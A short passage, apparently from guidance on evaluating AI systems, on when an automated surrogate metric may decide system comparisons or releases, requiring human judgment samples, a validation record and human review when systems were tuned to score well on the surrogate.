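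The most demanding use of a surrogate is to let it decide alone which system is better or whether to release one. If there is an outcome to check against, such as whether the code runs, the developer should measure it directly or fit the surrogate to it. Otherwise, she needs new human judgments of a sample of outputs from each system, with a margin of error well below the difference she wants to detect. She also needs a record showing that the surrogate's verdicts matched people's on past changes of the same kind.

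Reviewers should decide when the predicted difference is smaller than that margin or when the mean residual is clearly different from zero. They should also decide whenever someone has trained the system or selected its outputs to score well on the surrogate, even if an earlier version passed every check.
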